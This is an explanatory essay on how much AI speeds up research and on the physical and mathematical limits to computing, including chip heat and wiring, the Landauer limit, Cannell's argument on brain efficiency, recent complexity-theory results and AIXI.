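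Progress can also look steady when AI is contributing a lot to it. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the last. If a lab's AI systems raised its research output by a factor of 1.41 over each doubling, its progress would be steady, but without those systems it would have slowed down. This is one way AI could be a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains, as Kavukcuoglu said, without any acceleration in the company's index.

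TasteVal's rapid growth fits with much slower growth in research as a whole because choosing experiments is only one part of the work. Suppose that Opus 5.5 chose every experiment at a lab and was as efficient there as in the benchmark. It would have the same effect as 2.3 times the experiment compute, and on Greenblatt's formula research output would rise by

2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45

That is a 45 percent increase. For most of the three years that TasteVal covers, the models were worse than the best experts, so letting them choose experiments would have slowed a lab down. As long as people kept making those decisions, the models' efficiency could rise many times over in that period without speeding up the lab. Further doublings of efficiency would matter more now that the best model has passed the experts, but each would raise research output by only 37 percent on the same formula.

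## Physical and mathematical limits

However much AI speeds up research, no discovery will let a signal travel faster than light or a chip run without giving off heat. Some limits already affect what engineers build, while others are too remote to matter in any realistic forecast.

### Heat, memory and the ceiling for ordinary chips

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon. Warming a gram of water by 1 °C takes 4.2 joules, so if the cooling water warms by 10 °C, the chip needs

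700 ÷ (4.2 × 10) ≈ 17 grams of water per second

or about a litre a minute. A gigawatt of hardware needs 24 tonnes a second. Operators can circulate that much water if they pay for the pumps and pipes, but the coolant has to get close to the heat, which is difficult in a solid block of circuits. A block that is twice as wide, deep and high gives off eight times as much heat through four times as much surface. Processors are therefore still nearly flat. A brain can be a solid lump because it produces only 20 watts in 1.3 litres, with blood running all through it.

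Flat chips make it harder to supply data. When engineers halve the size of a chip's parts, four times as many transistors fit in the same area, but only twice as many wires fit along its edge. Each transistor then gets half as much data from outside. The data also cost energy to move, about 10⁻¹³ joules per bit for each millimetre of ordinary chip wiring. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads 22 terabytes, or 1.76 × 10¹⁴ bits, from its memory every second. Each centimetre those bits travel would cost

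1.76 × 10¹⁴ × 10 × 10⁻¹³ = 176 watts

This gives designers a second reason, besides delay, to put memory as close to the arithmetic as they can.

There is a limit to how far better design can reduce the energy per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in almost every processor. They derived one bound from the energy lost in the wires and another from the main uses of energy in a chip designed purely for efficiency. Their combined estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

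Most of that room seems to remain. Rubin does 5 × 10¹⁶ such operations a second. If it draws about 2 kilowatts, it does 2.5 × 10¹³ per joule, about 190 times below the ceiling. Comparing the two factors doesn't measure progress since 2023, because the H100, the leading AI chip then, had no 4-bit arithmetic. If efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year, as computing per dollar has, chips will reach the ceiling in about 13 years. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu aimed only to get the ceiling's order of magnitude right. At the same rate, chips would reach a ceiling ten times lower in about 7 years and one ten times higher in about 19.

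### Size against speed

Light crosses a kilometre in 3.3 microseconds. If every part of a machine that wide must hear from every other part before the next step, the machine can take at most

1 ÷ 0.0000033 ≈ 300,000 steps per second

In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil used this calculation to argue against the idea of one enormous chip with a separate multiplier for every connection. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about 2 square kilometres, so a single clock could not run much above 300 kHz.

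| Machine | Width | One-way signal time | Most steps per second as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 10 billion |
| Row of racks | 30 m | 0.1 microseconds | 10 million |
| Data centre | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 300,000 |
| Continent-wide network | 4,000 km | 13 milliseconds | 75 |
| Human brain, at 5 m per second | 15 cm | 30 milliseconds | 33 |

The table uses the speed of light in a vacuum for everything except the brain. Signals in glass fibre take 50% longer, and waiting for a reply doubles the time.

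For all the parts of a machine to exchange signals ten times as often, the machine has to be ten times smaller in each dimension, which leaves a thousandth of the volume for parts. But few jobs need every part to communicate with every other at each step, so engineers give each region its own clock, let the regions exchange messages, and put parts that communicate often next to each other. If two halves of a program exchange data across a kilometre of fibre once every millisecond, the round trip takes 10 microseconds, so they spend only 1 percent of the time waiting.

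Pipelining is another way to hide delay. If 100 chips in a row each work on an item for 1 microsecond and then need 5 microseconds to send it on, an item takes 600 microseconds to get through. But each chip can start on the next item as soon as it finishes the last, so one result comes out every microsecond. A language model can fill such a pipeline when it serves many users, but not when it writes text for only one, because it needs each token before it can start on the next.

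### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing information must produce heat. Picture a bit as one gas particle in a box, where the left half means 0 and the right half means 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle on the left wherever it started. A machine can do this by taking out the partition and pushing a piston in from the right until the particle has only half the box. One particle in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work from the full volume to half of it, at constant temperature, gives

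energy = *kT* × ln 2

and all of it ends up as heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed. The limit is 100 times lower at 3 kelvin than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 3 kelvin up to room temperature.

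Present hardware uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes 1.6 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Dividing 700 watts by that number gives 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switch, including the energy used by wires and memory, or about 15,000 times the limit. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain uses between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic operation, 10 to 100 million times the limit. A synapse does much more than erase one bit, so we can't conclude from these figures that transistors are more efficient.

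Chips can't get all the way down to the limit, because heat makes atoms and electrons jostle, and a switch with too little energy flips by accident. The chance of an error is roughly

*e*^(−*E*/*kT*)

for a switch with energy barrier *E*. An H100 makes 10²⁵ switches in about a week. To keep the errors down to one a week, the barrier has to be about 58 *kT*, or 83 times the Landauer limit. If every switch turned that much energy into heat, today's chips would have room for an improvement of about 15,000 ÷ 83, or 180-fold. This is close to the gap that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's ceiling leaves, although the two calculations rest on such different assumptions that the match is partly luck.

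A machine could in principle recover most of the energy in each barrier. Also, the Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. An ordinary AND gate erases some each time it operates, because it takes in two bits and puts out one. A reversible gate keeps enough information to work out its inputs from its output. For example, it can pass on the first bit unchanged and flip the second whenever the first is 1. Applying this gate twice restores both bits.

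A reversible computer would work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. For a calculation with 10¹² intermediate bits and a 64-bit answer, erasing every intermediate bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ joules. A perfect reversible computer would need only about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, to erase the old answer before the next one.

Real reversible computers would fall well short of this. They have to run slowly to lose little energy to friction and resistance, they need extra memory for intermediate results, and running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a forum discussion, the writer Jacob Cannell also objects that ordinary circuits erase small errors at every step, whereas in a reversible machine errors build up until something corrects them, and correcting them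 uses energy. Reversible computing removes the theoretical floor on energy use, but nobody has shown that a large, fast machine could get far below it.

Physics also limits speed. Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. A kilogram of H100 hardware performs about 10³¹ times fewer switching operations per second, so this limit does not affect any forecast.

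### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell is better known for claiming that the brain is close to the best practical 10-watt computer, barring exotic technology such as reversible circuits. Ten watts is Cannell's figure for the brain, half the usual one. On this view, nobody could make the brain much faster, smaller or more energy-efficient without making it worse in another respect, and chips are approaching the same limit. If so, machines that match the brain will already have made most of the possible gains in hardware efficiency, and better hardware could not improve them much further.

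The calculation starts with the synapse, which in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. It does this with moving charges, and the random behaviour of single charges blurs the result. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many charges, so *b* bits take about

2^(2*b*) charges

An eight-bit multiplication needs 65,536 charges. Cannell assumes about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per charge, an energy so low that single charges are unreliable. One multiplication then takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

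Cannell estimates that the brain's fibres total about a billion metres in length and carry 10 bits a second. If they were as energy-efficient as chip wires, carrying this traffic would take another watt. The brain's 10 watts would then be within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

Cannell also explains the brain's slowness this way. Running the same circuit faster takes proportionally more power, so a design that uses 10 watts at 1 kHz would use 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. With a fixed energy budget, a slow machine can have a much larger memory than a fast one.

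A critic in the discussion doubted that the brain could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Each spike releases about 10,000 molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions through the membrane, and the cell then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it during learning.

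The answer depends heavily on how precise a synapse must be. At the 4.7 bits that Olin-Ammentorp cites, the formula gives about 680 charges, which lowers Cannell's minimum for the synapses almost 100-fold. Cannell answers that a learning system must store its synaptic strengths at around 8 bits to add up many small, noisy corrections, even if it can use them at 4 bits. That is true of many artificial networks, but the brain may learn differently.

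The wiring estimate also has a weakness, because the energy a chip wire uses is not a physical minimum. Another critic pointed to network cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That comes to between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per bit per millimetre, at least 20 times less than a chip wire uses. Merkle's figure for an axon, 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre, is about as low. However, thick cables and axons take up much more space than chip wires.

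Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's ceiling also conflicts with Cannell's conclusion. If a synaptic operation takes one multiplication and one addition, the best possible conventional chip would do 2,350 trillion synaptic operations per joule, compared with 3.5 to 35 trillion for the brain, making the chip 67 to 670 times as efficient. Even if the chip used 8-bit arithmetic and that took four times as much energy as 4-bit, it would still be at least 17 times as efficient as the brain.

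A different reply accepts the physics and denies that it matters much. Suppose that a machine needs 1,000 times the brain's power to do the same work. It uses 20 kilowatts, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs

20 × $0.10 = $2 an hour

which is less than the minimum wage in many rich countries. Cannell points out that the world's entire electricity supply, less than 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines, and that a robot has to carry its energy with it. But he agrees that the supply of chips was a much tighter limit than electricity at the time of the discussion, in 2023.

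Cannell gives good reasons to expect that chips won't become millions of times more efficient than brains as long as they use ordinary circuits. His reasons to expect AI progress to slow at the human level are weaker, because a limit on the energy per operation doesn't limit how much better software can use each operation.

### Hard problems

Mathematics limits how quickly some tasks can be done, whatever the hardware. Computer scientists regard a method as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient methods. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes" answer. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would provide an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that P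 and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has an efficient method.

The classic example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and a computer that tried 10¹⁵ a second would need 40 million years to try them all. Yet engineers use SAT programs every day to check chips and software. In an interview reprinted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Ryan Williams of MIT says that SAT is very hard in the worst case but that programs handle it fairly well in practice.

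The difference exists because the theoretical limit concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, every efficient SAT program must fail on some inputs, but not necessarily on the ones people care about. Conditions that describe a real chip have a lot of structure, which a good program can use to rule out huge numbers of settings at once.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, implies that even approximate answers to some problems are hard to find. In a unique game, each variable gets one of a fixed set of labels, and each constraint links two variables so that either one's label determines the other's. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, trying each label for one variable and following the links will quickly find it. The problem becomes hard when even the best labelling violates a few constraints.

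*What the Machine Invented* (2026) states that, for any small numbers *ε* and *δ*, an efficient procedure turns a 3-SAT problem, in which each condition involves at most three variables, into a unique game. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, some labelling satisfies at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the game's constraints; otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than a fraction *δ*. A program that could efficiently distinguish games in which at least 99 percent of the constraints can hold from games in which at most 1 percent can would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best earlier result separated only games in which about half the constraints can hold from games in which almost none can.

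The theorem has consequences for many practical problems, but only if P differs from NP, as the encyclopedia article *Unique games conjecture* notes. If P equals NP, 3-SAT is easy, and the procedure doesn't prove that any problem is hard. One practical problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A 1995 method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. If P differs from NP, the proof means that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage on every network. If the best division cuts 1,000 links, the method guarantees at least 878, but an ordinary program may well find 995 on a particular road map or circuit.

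Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, *n*. Researchers had used it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of those results survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which allows the exponent to be a little less than *n* but not as low as *n*^0.99 or *n* to any other fixed power below 1.

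The disproof doesn't give anyone a faster program either. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, a problem with as many conditions as variables would need about 2⁴²⁰ (10¹²⁶) conditions, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For general 3-SAT problems, the number of variables would have to be about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

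| Statement | Meaning | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | some easily checked problems have no efficient method | open |
| Unique Games Conjecture | even rough answers to some problems are NP-hard to find | proved |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT takes exponential time | disproved |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | SAT takes almost exponential time | open |
| VP ≠ VNP | an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP | proved |
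| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | quantum computers need structure in a problem for an exponential speed-up | proved |

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, but reports that Scott Aaronson now feels a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. The last result in the table measures speed by how often a computer has to consult its input, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026).

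Language models spend most of their computing on multiplying matrices, and AI has found an exact limit here too. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explains OpenAI's proof that the exponent can be as low as 2.25. Root.cz reports that in November OpenAI also proved that the exponent can go no lower. For *n* = 10,000, the count falls from 10¹² to 10⁹, ignoring the constant factors. Those constants matter a great deal, and an assessment that Mowshowitz quotes found no case yet in which the new method is faster in practice.

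Even a proved limit may not apply when a small risk of error is acceptable. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, shows that checking a matrix product with certainty takes about as many operations as computing it, again *n*^2.25. But a computer can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes about *n*² operations, ten times fewer at *n* = 10,000. Repeating this a few times makes a missed error extremely unlikely.

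### The best possible learner

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that sets a limit on how well anything can learn from data. Genewein and colleagues treat it as the end point of machine intelligence. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*L*, so simpler explanations count for more. As observations arrive, AIXI shifts weight away from programs that predicted them badly. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining programs.

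A simplified version shows how little data this takes. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits produces a sequence of zeros and ones, and a learner always predicts whichever digit has more weight behind it. Whenever the learner is wrong, it discards the programs that predicted the wrong digit, which held at least half the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

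No agent can earn more reward than AIXI on average over all these environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. A specialised program can still do better in a particular environment or on a narrow set of tests.

Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could use it inside a second program that runs forever when the first predicts it will stop, and stops when the first predicts it will run forever. The first program's prediction about the second would then be wrong either way.

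Limiting the search makes it computable but still hopeless. There are 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Running each for only 1,000 steps, on all the world's AI chips as of January 2026, would take

1.3 × 10³³ ÷ (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 2,700 years, and each extra bit doubles the time. Practical learners have to find good explanations without trying them all. AIXI proves that a best learner exists in theory, but it gives no measure of how close a practical system can get.

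### What thinking can't supply

Even AIXI could not learn from measurements that nobody has taken. Suppose a fault has 1,000 equally likely causes and each test gives a yes or no answer. Ten tests can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, while nine can distinguish only 512, so any method that always finds the cause needs at least ten tests in some cases. A clever engineer may need only ten tests where a careless one uses hundreds, but no amount of intelligence can guarantee finding the cause with nine.

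In chaotic systems such as the weather, better measurements bring diminishing returns. If errors double every two days, a forecast based on measurements 1,000 times more precise takes about ten more doublings, or 20 days, to become equally inaccurate. Making the measurements a million times more precise adds only about 40 days. The real gain is smaller because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster.

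Genewein and colleagues also list experiments that have to run in real time because nobody can simulate them precisely enough, including those on living things, economies and societies. Researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a drug keeps patients alive that long. They could look for an early sign in the blood that predicts survival, but they would first need long trials to show that the sign is reliable.

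Moving things takes time as well. A robot arm that shifts an object one metre in a time *t*, speeding up for half the way and slowing down for the rest, needs an acceleration of

4 ÷ *t*² metres per second squared

If a robot arm speeds up for half the distance and slows down for the other half, moving an object one metre in one second takes an acceleration of 4 m/s², less than half that of a falling stone. Moving it the same distance in a millisecond takes 4 million m/s², about 400,000 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would destroy both the arm and the object.

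### How far away each limit is

A common yardstick for the physical limits is the time hardware would take to reach them if it kept improving 1.5-fold a year.

| Limit | Gap above present systems | Years at 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heat removal, memory bandwidth, delay across a site | none | 0 |
| Efficiency of conventional chips | about 190-fold | 13 |
| Landauer limit, per transistor switch | about 15,000-fold | 24 |
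| Bremermann's limit | about 10³¹-fold | 176 |

Missing data and experiments that must run in real time also hold back projects today. The ceiling for conventional chips is near enough to affect a forecast for the 2030s. The Landauer limit matters mainly because reliable switches need extra energy above it. A forecast that goes beyond the ceiling would have to assume reversible circuits or another new kind of hardware.

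Mathematical limits can't be placed on this scale. Even some small problems are already too hard for computers in the worst case, but computers can often get around this by using a problem's structure or accepting a slightly worse answer. Codebreaking is an exception because cipher designers deliberately choose the hardest cases. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If the cipher has no weakness to exploit, a machine testing 10²² keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁷ years to try them all.
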